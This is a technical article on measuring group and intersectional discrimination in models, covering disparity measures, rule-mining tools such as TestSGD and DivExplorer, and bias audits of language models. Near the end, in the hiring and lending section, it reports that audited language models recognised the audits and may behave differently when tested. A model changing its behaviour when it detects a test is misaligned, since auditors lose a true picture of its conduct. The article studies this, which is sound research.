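The bank refuses black women twice as often as other people and approves them less than a tenth as often, and both figures describe the same 100 women. The odds ratio is the easiest measure to misread. It compares the odds of refusal, which are 95 to 5 for black women and 705 to 795 for other people, so a ratio of 21 does not mean that refusal is 21 times as likely. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when refusals are rare.

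All four measures agree on whether the group does worse. If p₁ is greater than p₂, the risk difference is above 0, the risk ratio and odds ratio are above 1, and the relative chance is below 1. They disagree about which disparities are largest, as two invented groups show:

| | Refused in group | Refused elsewhere | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Relative chance | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
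| Group P | 10% | 2% | 0.08 | 5.0 | 0.92 | 5.4 |
| Group Q | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6.0 |

The risk ratio ranks group P well ahead, but the other three measures rank group Q first. The order matters because an analyst with millions of rules will read only the top of the list.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, tested how much the choice of measure changes which rules rank highest. They mined rules from the German Credit data with a minimum support of 2%, ranked them by each measure, and compared the top 1,000. The risk ratio and the odds ratio produced similar lists, as did the risk difference and relative chance. The lists for the risk ratio and relative chance overlapped least.

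The top rule by risk ratio scored 9.5 and the 1,000th scored 2.1. An analyst who ranked by odds ratio instead would miss no rule with a risk ratio above 2.5. But one who ranked by relative chance would miss a rule with a risk ratio of 7.8 and spend time on another with a risk ratio of only 1.24. Even when two lists contained the same rules, their order mostly differed, so working down one list is a poor way to find the top rules of another early.

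Pedreschi and colleagues see this as a legal problem because they associate the risk ratio with the EU's Court of Justice and relative chance with US laws and courts. Their conclusion swaps the two, but the version in the body of the paper fits the US four-fifths guideline, which compares selection rates. If they are right, European and American investigators with the same file would start with largely different suspicions. The labels in this file record repayments, so the study is evidence about how the measures behave, not about any bank.

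### Compared with whom?

Every measure also needs a reference group. The four measures above use everyone else in the context, while extended lift uses the whole context, including the protected group. When Pedreschi and colleagues changed only the reference group, the top-1,000 lists had few rules in common. The rule with the highest risk ratio wasn't in the top 1,000 by extended lift.

The reason is that a large group pulls the overall rate towards its own. For differences between rates, the relationship is exact:

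gap to the overall rate = gap to everyone else × share of people outside the group

If a group makes up 90% of the context, its gap to the overall rate is a tenth of its gap to everyone else. Ratios shrink too, but not by a fixed factor. In the New York example, black applicants have an extended lift of 3. If they are 10% of the applicants, the refusal rate for everyone else is 19.4% and the risk ratio is 3.9. If they are 30%, the rate for everyone else is 3.6% and the risk ratio is 21.

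A tester can also compare a group with the best-treated group. Zhou and colleagues' COMPAS model, for example, predicted a low risk of reoffending for 36.4% of African-American men. Their output lists the overall rate and the rate for white defendants, and the rate for everyone else follows from the size of the group:

| Reference group | Predicted low risk | Gap for African-American men |
|---|---|---|
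| All defendants | 55.8% | −19.4 points |
| Everyone except African-American men | 70.2% | −33.8 points |
| White defendants (the best-treated group listed) | 70.7% | −34.3 points |

Men make up 81% of the records, and their rate is 1.4 points below the overall rate but 7.1 points below the rate for women. A tester who ignores gaps under 5 points would notice men's lower rate only by comparing it with the rate for women.

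The overall rate is a convenient single baseline for a long list of groups, but it understates the difference between a large group and everyone else. Comparing each group with everyone else avoids this, though the reference group is then very mixed and changes with each rule set. Comparing with the best-treated group gives the largest contrast, but which group that is depends on which groups the search includes. Adding smaller groups to the search can raise the highest rate but cannot lower it.

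On the COMPAS data, Themis returned a gap of 59.8% between the best- and worst-treated combinations of sex and age, but did not identify those combinations. TestSGD does identify the group, but its group fairness score is the *absolute* difference between the favourable-prediction rates inside and outside the group. Zhou and colleagues report a score of 0.33 for African-American men, with a margin of error of 0.04, which is consistent with the 33.8 points in the table. A group that the model favoured by 33 points would get the same score, so the tester has to compare the two rates to find out who benefits.

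### Error rates and DivExplorer

So far the measures have compared decisions without asking whether they were right. Pastor and colleagues' tool, DivExplorer, can compare error rates instead. It calculates a group's divergence:

divergence = rate in the group − rate in the whole dataset

In the COMPAS records, the false positive rate is 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. The overall rate is 8.8%, so the divergence is 22 percentage points. Divergence keeps its sign, so a positive value here means that the tool wrongly rates people in the group as high-risk more often than average. The tool also failed to give a high-risk rating to 92.9% of white defendants over 45 who reoffended, compared with 69.8% of all reoffenders.

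Pastor and colleagues measure how much each condition contributes to a group's divergence, such as the 22 points for a group with four conditions. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, to divide the divergence among the conditions. The method adds the conditions one at a time, measures how much the divergence changes at each step, and averages each condition's changes over every possible order.

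The ten loan applicants from the previous section make a small enough example to do by hand. Their approval rate falls from 60% overall to 0% for black women aged 40 or over, so the divergence to divide up is −60 points. (The rates in between are 50% for "female", 40% for each of the other two conditions and 25% for each pair.)

| Order in which the conditions join | Female | Black | 40 or over |
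|---|---|---|---|
| Female, black, 40 or over | −10 | −25 | −25 |
| Female, 40 or over, black | −10 | −25 | −25 |
| Black, female, 40 or over | −15 | −20 | −25 |
| Black, 40 or over, female | −25 | −20 | −15 |
| 40 or over, female, black | −15 | −25 | −20 |
| 40 or over, black, female | −25 | −15 | −20 |
| Average | −16.7 | −21.7 | −21.7 |

In the third row, for example, "black" lowers the rate from 60% to 40%, "female" lowers it to 25%, and "40 or over" lowers it to 0%. The averages add up to −60, apart from rounding. "Female" alone has a divergence of only −10, but its contribution is larger because it lowers the rate more when combined with the other attributes.

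With many conditions it's quicker to group the orders that give the same change. For a condition c in a rule set R with n conditions, the contribution is

Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ Δ(S with c added) − Δ(S) ]

where S runs over every subset of R that leaves out c, |S| is the number of conditions in S, and Δ is the divergence. The search has already calculated all of these divergences, since every subset of a frequent rule set is frequent too.

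For the 22-point group in the COMPAS records, having more than three prior offences contributes most to the divergence, followed by being African-American. Being male adds little. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, lowered the support threshold to 1.75% and found a more extreme group, men under 25 with more than three prior offences, whose divergence is 59.4 points. Removing "male" from the group's definition lowers the divergence to 52.7 points. Age and prior offences contribute about equally, and sex again adds little.

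The same paper applies the method to the first-year grades of 21,791 American law students. Black men with low entrance-test scores had the lowest average, 1.03 below the mean on a normalised scale. Race contributed by far the most to this difference, the test score a little and sex almost nothing. Pastor and colleagues treat the dominance of race as a warning that the result needs investigating. That seems suitably cautious, because a Shapley value divides up a number according to the data and doesn't explain why the students got those grades.

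Shapley values can also mislead when conditions are correlated. If two conditions always pick out the same people, each gets half the credit it would get alone. So if a search includes both race and a neighbourhood that closely follows race, some of the credit for race can go to the neighbourhood. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge this effect and advise also looking at the shorter rule sets, where each condition appears without the other.

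Some conditions have contributions of the opposite sign. Pastor and colleagues call a condition "corrective" if adding it to a group's definition brings the group's rate closer to the overall rate. For example, African-American men charged with a felony have a false *negative* rate 12.3 points below the overall rate, but the gap shrinks to 1.1 points for those with one to three prior offences.

DivExplorer measures a condition's effect across the whole dataset by its "global" divergence, a weighted average of the changes in divergence when the condition is added to other rule sets. By this measure, being African-American matters almost as much in the COMPAS records as having more than three prior offences. Considered alone, being African-American has a divergence of only 5.1 points, so an analyst who looked at single conditions would rank it much lower.

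DivExplorer can also shorten its output by dropping any rule set that would have nearly the same divergence with one condition removed. On a census income dataset, with a tolerance of 5 points, this cut the list from 4,534 rule sets to 40. Two conditions in the original top result, being white and having no capital gains, had contributed little to its divergence, so it was reduced to "married, professional".

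Pastor and colleagues tested DivExplorer with 35 computer science students. They altered the COMPAS training data so that everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge appeared to have reoffended, trained a neural network on it, and asked the students which groups were most affected by the network's errors. Of those who saw DivExplorer's output, 89% named the group or one of its two conditions, compared with 37.5% of those who saw explanations of individual predictions from a tool called LIME and 20% of those who saw only example cases. But the students were split into four groups, so each percentage is based on about nine people. The planted bias was also a short combination of conditions, which is the kind of pattern DivExplorer lists and LIME was not designed to find.

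### The same group under two metrics

Fairpriori's COMPAS results depend heavily on which rate the tester compares. Zhou and colleagues first compared how often the model predicted a low risk. They then used predictive parity, which here compares how often those low-risk predictions were right.

| Group | Predicted low risk | Gap to overall | Low-risk predictions that were right | Gap to overall |
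|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 55.8% | | 76.7% | |
| African-American men | 36.4% | −19.4 | 67.6% | −9.2 |
| African-Americans aged 25 to 45 | 46.6% | −9.3 | 66.6% | −10.1 |
| White men | 69.7% | +13.9 | 80.9% | +4.2 |

The 9.2-point difference on the second metric concerns African-American men whom the model classified as *unlikely* to reoffend. According to the records, about 32% of these men went on to reoffend, compared with 23% of all defendants with a low-risk prediction. If anything, the model's low-risk predictions for these men erred in their favor. Zhou and colleagues instead describe the 9.2 points as a higher probability that the model classifies these men as likely to reoffend, and read the table roughly as showing that they are at a disadvantage on both metrics, though less so on the second.

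The two minus signs therefore have opposite implications. The model gives African-American men a low-risk prediction much less often, and when it does, the prediction is less reliable. Zhou and colleagues consider predictive parity the better choice here because African-Americans in these records reoffend more often. That is one side of a dispute over COMPAS, which a later section covers. The choice of metric also changes which group fares worst. African-American men fare worst on favourable predictions, while African-Americans aged 25 to 45 fare worst on predictive parity, even though their gap in favourable predictions is less than half that of African-American men.

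## What has the search found in trained neural networks?

TestSGD combines the steps described so far into one search. Zhang and Wang ran it on eight neural networks. The largest gap it found was about 6.5 percentage points in each of the two networks that take text as input, and 62.4 points in a network trained on the COMPAS records.

### How TestSGD works

The tester supplies a network, its training data and a list of sensitive features. TestSGD then goes through four steps:

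1. Build rule sets from the sensitive features and keep those with a support of at least 5%. (The next section looks at this threshold.)
2. For each rule set, generate at least 1,000 inputs that satisfy it and 1,000 that don't, and run the network on all of them.
3. Calculate the group fairness score, which is the absolute gap between the two rates of favourable predictions.
4. Rank the rule sets by score, and report those above the gap that the tester will tolerate.

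TestSGD generates inputs because a small group may have too few real records to give a precise rate. To make an input, it picks a real record at random from the group, chooses one non-sensitive feature, and raises or lowers it by 1 if it is a whole number or by 0.01 if it is a decimal. For example, it might change a man's weekly working hours from 40 to 41.

Zhang and Wang run these steps on the income example from the first section, which uses census records and the rule set "male, white, aged 40 to 59". The network predicts a high income for 283 of 1,000 generated men who fit the rule set and for 91 of 1,000 generated people who don't. The score is |28.3% − 9.1%| = 19.2 points, with a margin of error of 4.6 points.

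Because the nudges are so small, the generated people keep all the correlations in the real data. If the real middle-aged white men work longer hours than other people, the generated ones do too, and a network that used only working hours would still show a gap between the groups. TestSGD never changes a person's race to check whether the prediction changes.

TestSGD comes closer to doing that for text. Zhang and Wang use a list of 48 identity terms in four categories (gender, race, religion and age), where "gender" includes sexual orientation. To get comments that contain "gay", TestSGD takes comments with any term from the gender category and replaces only that term with "gay", so "I am a lesbian" becomes "I am a gay".

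TestSGD also calculates support differently for text. It counts a comment towards "gay, taoist" if the comment contains *any* gender term and *any* religious term, so the rule set can pass the threshold even if no real comment contains both words.

### The eight networks

Six of the networks have six layers and take structured records as input. The other two combine convolutional and recurrent layers and take Wikipedia discussion comments or film reviews as input. All are small by current standards. The table gives the highest-scoring rule set for each network. It also gives the share of inputs that received the prediction named in the first column, both inside and outside the group.

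| Data and prediction | Top rule set | Inside | Outside | Score | Rule sets tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census: high income | Men aged 40–79, white or Asian/Pacific Islander | 29.9% | 9.7% | 20.2 | 880 | 14 min |
| Bank Marketing: will open a term deposit | Aged 10–89 | 3.3% | 41.5% | 38.2 | 34 | 2 min |
| German Credit: favourable | "Women" aged 60–69 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 21.9 | 53 | 2 min |
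| COMPAS: high risk | Men aged 40 or over, Hispanic or other race | 20.7% | 83.1% | 62.4 | 1,590 | 15 min |
| Law School: passes bar exam | Asian or black men | 84.5% | 99.5% | 15.0 | 17 | 18 s |
| Crime: violent community | Many divorced women, fewer white residents | 83.8% | 23.2% | 60.7 | 13,282 | 8 h |
| Wikipedia comments: toxic | "gay", "taoist" | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.5 | 732 | 10 h |
| Film reviews: positive | "european", "young" | 56.0% | 49.4% | 6.6 | 876 | 19 h |

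Run time depends on the dataset as well as the number of rule sets. Each rule set took about half a second on COMPAS but over a minute on the film reviews, because generating text is slow.

The Crime network makes predictions about communities. Its top rule set covers those where, on Zhang and Wang's reading, at least 40% of women are divorced and at most 80% of residents are white. The gap of 60.7 points is very large, but nobody in those communities has been refused anything yet. Any harm would depend on how somebody uses the prediction, such as to send more police.

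The Law School network predicts failure 31 times as often for Asian or black men (15.5%) as for everyone else (0.5%). This relative disparity is easy to miss because the network predicts that nearly everyone will pass. Sex seems to matter much less than race, because the network also predicts failure for 11.2% of Asian or black women.

The COMPAS result is harder to interpret. The network predicts a high risk for 20.7% of older Hispanic men, the group with the largest disparity, and for 83.1% of everyone else, so this group is treated *better*. Zhang and Wang still describe this as discrimination against the group, because their convention labels "high risk" as favourable. The 83.1% is also suspicious. "Everyone else" means most of the defendants, so this network must predict a high risk for most people in the file, whereas the model that Zhou and colleagues trained on COMPAS records predicted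 a low risk for 56%. The labels may have been reversed, in which case the older Hispanic men are treated worse. The paper doesn't settle this, so the figures below use its labels as published.

Zhang and Wang conclude that the text networks discriminate less, and suggest that each identity term has little influence among so many other words. That's plausible, but a gap of 6.5 points on the Wikipedia comments means the network flags the group's comments as toxic twice as often as others. The three rule sets with the highest scores pair "gay" with "taoist", "protestant" and "african american", with flagging rates of 13.0%, 12.9% and 12.5%. The second term barely changes the rate, so the problem is probably with "gay" on its own, although the ranking makes it look like three separate problems with intersectional groups.

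### Why the scores of other tools don't compare

Zhang and Wang also ran Themis and FairFictPlay on the six networks that use structured records. These are the scores for four of them, in percentage points:

| Data | TestSGD | Themis | FairFictPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 20.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| COMPAS | 62.4 | 67.3 | 22.4 |
| Law School | 15.0 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| Crime | 60.7 | no result after 24 hours | 38.8 |

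They take this to show that TestSGD finds worse discrimination than FairFictPlay. But each tool was built around a different score. For the bank in the first section, which approved 5% of black women, 45% of white men and 65% of everyone else, the three scores would be:

| Tool | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TestSGD | Black women against everyone else: 53% − 5% | 48 |
| Themis | Best-treated cell against worst-treated cell: 65% − 5% | 60 |
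| FairFictPlay | Gap to the overall rate × share of applicants: 45 × 6.25% | 2.8 |

Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap by the group's share so that a tiny group with an extreme rate doesn't dominate. As a result, the score doesn't single out the black women in the bank example. All four combinations of race and sex score 2.8, because each received 45 approvals too many or too few out of 1,600 applicants.

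That product can't exceed 25 points, and it reaches 25 only if a group contains half the people and the model approves all of them and nobody else. The 38.8 in the Crime row must therefore be a different quantity. Zhang and Wang probably measured the plain gap of the group that FairFictPlay found, though they don't say so. The comparison would still be unfair, because FairFictPlay searches for the largest product, which favours large groups, and large groups tend to have smaller gaps.

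Themis also differs from TestSGD in its inputs. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) had it draw them uniformly at random from everything the program could accept, which breaks the correlations that TestSGD preserves. They imagine a loan program that considers only income and savings. If the bank's older customers are richer, the program gives more of them loans, and TestSGD would report a gap by age. Among uniformly random applicants, age and savings are unrelated, so the gap disappears. Random inputs are therefore better for testing whether the program itself uses age, while predicting what will happen to the bank's customers calls for realistic ones.

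Uniform inputs have the drawback of giving rare or nonexistent kinds of people the same weight as common ones. On COMPAS, the two extreme groups Themis returned were Native American women aged 10 to 19 and men of "other race" in their sixties.

Themis's second score measures how often a prediction changes when only the person's sensitive features change. This is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, so the gap by race is zero, even though the program treats the two races differently. A search over rule sets on race would also miss this, because it only compares rates.

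### Retraining a network to close the gap

Zhang and Wang then tried to repair the networks. For each network, they generated more inputs from the group described by the top rule set and kept only those that received the prediction unusual for that group. For COMPAS, these were older Hispanic men whom the network had rated high-risk. They added these inputs to the training data, starting with 50 and going up to 10% of the original file, and retrained the network. Among the retrained networks that didn't lose accuracy, they kept the one with the lowest score.

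All eight scores fell. The table shows how the rates changed in five of the networks.

| Data and prediction | Group | Everyone else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: high risk | 20.7% → 80.9% | 83.1% → 85.1% | 62.4 → 4.2 |
| Census: high income | 29.9% → 18.9% | 9.7% → 8.8% | 20.2 → 10.1 |
| German Credit: favourable | 72.3% → 45.9% | 50.6% → 53.2% | 21.9 → 7.3 |
| Law School: passes | 84.5% → 92.3% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 15.0 → 7.5 |
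| Crime: violent community | 83.8% → 90.6% | 23.2% → 39.2% | 60.7 → 51.4 |

COMPAS is the paper's biggest success by score. (The paper's text gives the starting score as 57.7, but the rates fit 62.4.) The gap closed because the network now rates four in five of the older Hispanic men as high-risk, up from one in five. The high-risk rate for everyone else did not change, so neither group benefited.

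The method makes this outcome likely because it labels the added records with the network's own predictions. Retraining therefore trained the network to predict reoffending for these men without any evidence that more of them had reoffended. The small drop in overall accuracy, from 79.0% to 78.5%, doesn't show that the predictions for this group are still accurate. If the group makes up 5% of the records, a 60-point rise in the share predicted to reoffend changes 3% of all predictions, so accuracy would drop by only 3 points even if every change were a mistake.

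In the German Credit network, the group went from 22 points ahead of everyone else to 7 points behind. The score is unsigned, so this reversal counts as an improvement. In the Crime network, the communities in the group got *more* high-crime predictions than before, and the gap narrowed only because other communities got many more. Only the Law School network in the table clearly improved by treating the worse-off group better.

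Zhang and Wang measured each retrained network on the same rule set they had tried to fix, without running the whole search again, so a new disparity could have appeared in another group. There is reason to worry about this, because Galhotra and colleagues tested 12 programs designed to avoid discrimination and found that such programs could still discriminate heavily. Changing a person's sensitive features changed the output for as many as 98% of the inputs in some part of the input space.

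### Recommender systems

*FAIRREC* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later adapted TestSGD and Themis to four networks that recommend products, films or music, and compared both with a new search method. The new method uses two "swarms" of candidate groups. One moves towards the users who get the best recommendations and the other towards those who get the worst. The search shares good finds among the candidates.

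Checking all 53,058 groups of music listeners took four and a half hours. The swarms took around 35 minutes and usually found a gap at least 90% as large as the largest. TestSGD took about 45 minutes and missed most of the largest gaps, because they were in groups below its support threshold.

Those large gaps may not mean much, though. The film data has 6,040 users in 294 groups, or about 20 per group, and the music data has about five per group. Guo and colleagues say they excluded groups with less than 0.001% of users. That cutoff is 0.06 users in the film data, so a single user with unlucky recommendations could count as the most disadvantaged group. The swarm search finds the extreme groups faster, whatever their size, rather than mining frequent rule sets.

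### Bias in text that language models write

A language model that writes stories makes no "approve" or "refuse" decisions to count, but pattern mining can still help if it is applied to the output. The tester chooses the groups by changing the prompt, and the algorithm looks for sets of words that appear more often in one batch of texts than in the other. "He, him" is an ordinary itemset, but it describes what the model wrote, not the group that got worse results.

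Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, tested whether such tools can find a known bias. They had a language model write stories about male doctors, then changed the pronouns in some of them so that half the doctors were men in one batch and between 60% and 90% were men in the other. A tool passed if it listed any gendered pronoun among the differences between the batches.

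Two of the four mining tools did well. PySubgroup, which searches for subgroups with unusual distributions, passed at every level of bias. Premise, which looks for word combinations that help compress the texts, missed only the mildest bias (60%). With 80% male doctors, both needed 50 stories per batch, while a simple word-frequency score and GPT-4o needed only ten. But GPT-4o couldn't process the larger batches unless the researchers cut each story to its first two sentences. Cortana, another subgroup tool, failed even with 200 stories. SPuManTE failed with 50 and couldn't handle more.

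This test was lenient, since a tool could list a pronoun among any number of useless words and still pass. The tools did much worse on longer patterns. When Hedderich and colleagues made formal emails informal, Premise scored 0.37 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines the share of its patterns that were right with the share of real changes it found. PySubgroup, Cortana and the word-frequency score all got 0.

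They then used Premise on unaltered output. Asked for a short story about a doctor's day, a Llama model made the doctor a woman in 73% of stories. When the prompt named the doctor Smith, the doctor was a man in 99% of stories, and Premise listed "He, he" as a difference. With the name Li, the share of women rose from 56% in Llama 2 to 79% in Llama 3.1. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A finding that may last longer is that fewer than 60% of participants in a user study noticed the difference in the doctors' gender when given ten short texts from each side and no list of patterns.

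Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, looked for something subtler than pronouns. They had Llama 3.3 write pairs of stories in Spanish that differed in one detail, such as Ana, who is blind, having a work meeting, and Ana, who wears glasses, having a work meeting. They grouped short phrases with the same main words and scored each group of phrases:

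score = log(frequency in the disability stories ÷ frequency in the control stories)

"Turned into an inspiration" scores 1.57, which means it is nearly five times as frequent if the logarithm is natural. "Anyone can overcome" scores 3.38, and "shared laughs" scores −0.97. A model that keeps writing stories about inspiring blind women is repeating a stereotype that disabled people have long complained about, though one such story would be weak evidence on its own.

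This method counts phrases that meet a minimum frequency. It is not rule mining, because it doesn't search through combinations of conditions. The cutoff for reporting a phrase is also loose. Desimone and Alonso Alemany keep phrases that score above 0.5 or below −0.5. That is about one standard deviation of the scores they got by splitting the stories at random, so if those random scores follow a normal curve, about one in three would pass.

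### Does the combination add anything?

The three Wikipedia rule sets that include "gay" raise the question of whether a combination of features matters beyond its parts. TestSGD doesn't test this, but Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built an audit around it in *LLM GerryMandering*.

Suppose a language model rates women 3 points higher than average on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects add, a Muslim woman's profile lies √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average. That's further than for women or Muslims in general, so many audits would report an intersectional bias, even though being both Muslim and a woman has no effect beyond the two separate ones. Rahul and colleagues therefore predict each group's ratings by adding up the separate effects, and measure how far the real ratings are from that prediction.

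The bank in the first section has a true interaction by this test. Neither sex nor race has any effect on its own, so adding their separate effects gives a predicted approval rate of 50% for black women, but the actual rate is 5%.

The researchers had 14 language models rate 10,000 invented Indian people on items such as "This person is the life of the party". The descriptions varied gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste, and 738 pairs of values each applied to at least 50 people. In the 13 open models, the usual criterion flagged 52 pairs per model and the new test flagged 22, but only about nine pairs were flagged by both. In every model, the strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. When the researchers changed only the labels in a description, 12 of the 13 open models also showed an interaction between caste and class.

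The search covers a fixed list of pairs, so again it isn't rule mining. Rahul and colleagues found that rewording the prompt could change the direction of an interaction, and they treat the flagged pairs as leads to follow up. A person who gets a worse decision is no better off if it comes from two ordinary biases added together rather than from an interaction, but the distinction matters to whoever has to fix the model and to anyone who claims that a search found something single features would miss.

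### Faces

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited networks that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their groups combine demographic features, such as race and age, with photo conditions, such as lighting and sharpness. Their tool lists the combinations, drops those with too few photographs and ranks the rest by accuracy. The method resembles TestSGD with the length of the rule sets fixed in advance, but has no mining step.

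The largest gap was 26.4 points, for a network that was right on 92.3% of one collection of photographs but only 65.9% of those in its worst group. The results don't identify that group, which is a strange omission for a tool meant to name hidden groups. To two decimal places, the group's accuracy was 65.91%, which would result from 29 correct answers out of 44. If the group was that small, each photograph changed its accuracy by more than two points.

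Unlike Zhang and Wang, Aslam and colleagues repeated the whole audit after each attempt at repair. The largest reduction by any method left a gap of 16.7 points between overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst group. About 7 points of that reduction came from higher accuracy in the worst group, and about 3 came from lower overall accuracy. No method worked best on every collection.

### Hiring and lending

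The newer audits of language models in these areas start from groups that the researchers chose, and none of those described here mines rules. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) puts a language model in the role of a recruiter on a European freelance marketplace and tests whether it weighs the same qualifications differently for different groups. *HInter* (2025), a more general tool, rewrites identity terms in a text to find cases where changing two of them together alters a model's answer but changing either alone doesn't. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models on multiple-choice questions about preset combinations of identities.

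*Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) uses association rule mining and ranks rules with one or two conditions by lift. But it applies the rules to datasets, so they describe who is in the data rather than how a trained model treats those people.

The largest of the hiring and lending audits found almost nothing. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons they had fixed in advance showed a disparity that survived correction for the number of tests. The method could detect disparities, since it picked up ones they had planted.

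These results don't show that the models are fair. The models recognised an undisguised audit nearly every time, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. When two applications differed in only one detail, the models declared a tie, whether that detail was race or a hobby. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. The design also can't detect the kind of disparity that TestSGD finds in real records, where groups differ in income, work history or address as well as in name.

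## How large should a group have to be?

A support threshold makes the search faster and keeps out groups too small to measure reliably. If a file contains two Native American women and the model refuses both, their refusal rate is 100%, and without a threshold, chance results like this would fill the top of any ranking. Zhang and Wang also justify the threshold by saying that discrimination against a tiny group is "perhaps not as concerning" as discrimination against a sizeable one.

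The drawback of a minimum group size is that it excludes the smallest minorities from the search. At a threshold of 5%, at most 20 groups can qualify unless some overlap.

Faster computers make the time saved by a minimum group size less important, and more data makes small groups measurable, but neither changes how much a small group matters. The argument that small groups matter less is also the weakest, because a refused applicant loses just as much when few people share her race and age. Němeček and colleagues concede that methods are inadequate for dealing with intersectional bias if they neglect small groups, but still think it's worth checking every group that has enough data.

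### The same networks at different thresholds

TestSGD's usual threshold is 5%. Zhang and Wang also ran it at four other thresholds on two of their networks, with these results (scores in percentage points):

| Threshold | Law School: worst group | Score | COMPAS: worst group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Black men | 16.3 | Men aged 40 or over, Hispanic or other race | 62.4 |
| 5% | Asian or black men | 15.0 | Men aged 40 or over, Hispanic or other race | 62.4 |
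| 10% | Asian or white men | 1.0 | Men aged 20 or over, Hispanic or other race | 43.9 |
| 20% | Asian or white men | 0.9 | None | None |
| 50% | Men of other race | 0.3 | None | None |

A tester who set the minimum group size at 5% would report that the Law School network predicts failure far more often for Asian or black men than for everyone else, but with a 10% minimum would report that no group differs from the rest by more than one point.

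A higher threshold leaves fewer groups to choose from, so apart from sampling error the worst score can't rise. The experiment therefore mainly shows where the score drops, but some of its figures can't be right. On Law School, raising the threshold from 5% to 10% removed only one of 17 rule sets. Three rule sets had scores above 10 points at 5%: Asian or black men, Asian or black women (11.1) and black women (10.2). At least two of these should have remained at 10%, so either the count or the worst score of 1.0 reported there is wrong. The last row is also odd, because men of "other race" were surely not half of American law students.

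Zhang and Wang argue that a threshold as low as 1% wastes a lot of time on uninteresting groups, such as men aged 100 or over. But the run at 1% took only four and a half minutes longer than the run at 5% on COMPAS, and 28 seconds longer on Law School. Time matters more for data with many sensitive features, such as the data on American communities. Men aged 100 or over are also unlikely to make up 1% of any of these datasets, so a 1% threshold would already exclude them.

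### What Fairpriori's default hides

Fairpriori's default threshold of 50% produced no intersectional groups on COMPAS. At 25%, Zhou and colleagues found four, but none could be a group of women, because women make up only 19% of the records.

The published figures are enough to work out what Fairpriori missed. African-Americans make up 51.4% of the records and African-American men 42.5%, which leaves 8.9% for African-American women. Subtracting the men's low-risk predictions from those for all African-Americans shows that the model predicted a low risk for 43.4% of the women. That is 12.5 points below the overall rate. The gap was smaller, at 9.3 points, for African-Americans aged 25 to 45, whom Fairpriori did list.

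The same subtraction gives a rate of 73.9% for white women, higher than for any group in the output. The model's rates for white and African-American women therefore differ by about 30 percentage points, but neither group appears in the output.

### Percentages and people

A minimum group size set as a percentage means more records in a larger data set. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that 2% is 20 records in the German Credit data but 976 in Adult, a file of 48,842 census records. They consider 2% reasonable for German Credit but too high for Adult, because discrimination in a narrow context is likely to involve far fewer than 976 people.

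How precisely a tester can measure a group's rate depends on the number of people, not on their share of the file. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p among n people is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 50%, the margin of error is 22 percentage points with 20 people and 3 points with 976. A tester who wants a margin of 5 points needs about 385 people, which is 38.5% of German Credit but 0.8% of Adult.

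Papers also differ in whom they count towards the minimum size. TestSGD and Fairpriori count everyone in the group, whereas Pedreschi and colleagues count only the members with the unfavourable outcome, because that outcome is part of their rule. A group of 20 whom the bank always refuses would meet a minimum of 20 refusals, and so would a group of 100 whom it refuses 20% of the time. Badly treated groups can therefore meet their threshold at a smaller size, which suits a search for bad treatment.

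Guo and colleagues, who tested recommender systems, ran TestSGD at several much lower thresholds. The table shows results for one of their networks. The gap is the difference between the best- and worst-treated groups in how reliably the network ranks a product or film the user chose above one the user didn't. The last column comes from a search of practically all groups.

| Data | Threshold | Smallest group allowed | Largest gap found | Largest gap in any group |
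|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (6,040 users) | 1% | 61 people | 6.8 | 25.4 |
| Films | 0.5% | 31 people | 8.6 | 25.4 |
| Black Friday sales (5,889 users) | 0.5% | 30 people | 2.5 | 24.7 |
| Black Friday sales | 0.2% | 12 people | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| Amazon purchases (175,878 users) | 0.5% | 880 people | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Amazon purchases | 0.2% | 352 people | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Guo and colleagues point out that a high threshold can make TestSGD give the wrong answer about which network is fairest. On the film data, one of the four networks had the largest gap in how varied its recommendations were when measured by the full search, but the smallest when measured by TestSGD with a 1% threshold.

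But the full search may be the misleading one. In the Amazon data, groups of at least 352 people show 95% of the largest gap. In the two small files, the largest gaps are more than three times as big, and most of that difference appears only when the search includes groups of about 30 people or fewer. Chance would produce this pattern, but the files also differ in other ways (the Amazon groups reflect buying habits, not demographics), so the comparison can't prove that chance is the cause.

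A lower threshold also makes the choice of measure matter more. With a 2% threshold on the German Credit data, Pedreschi and colleagues got almost the same top rules whether they ranked by difference from the overall refusal rate or by ratio to the overall approval rate. At 0.5%, the two lists had to be at least 500 rules long before they shared half their rules.

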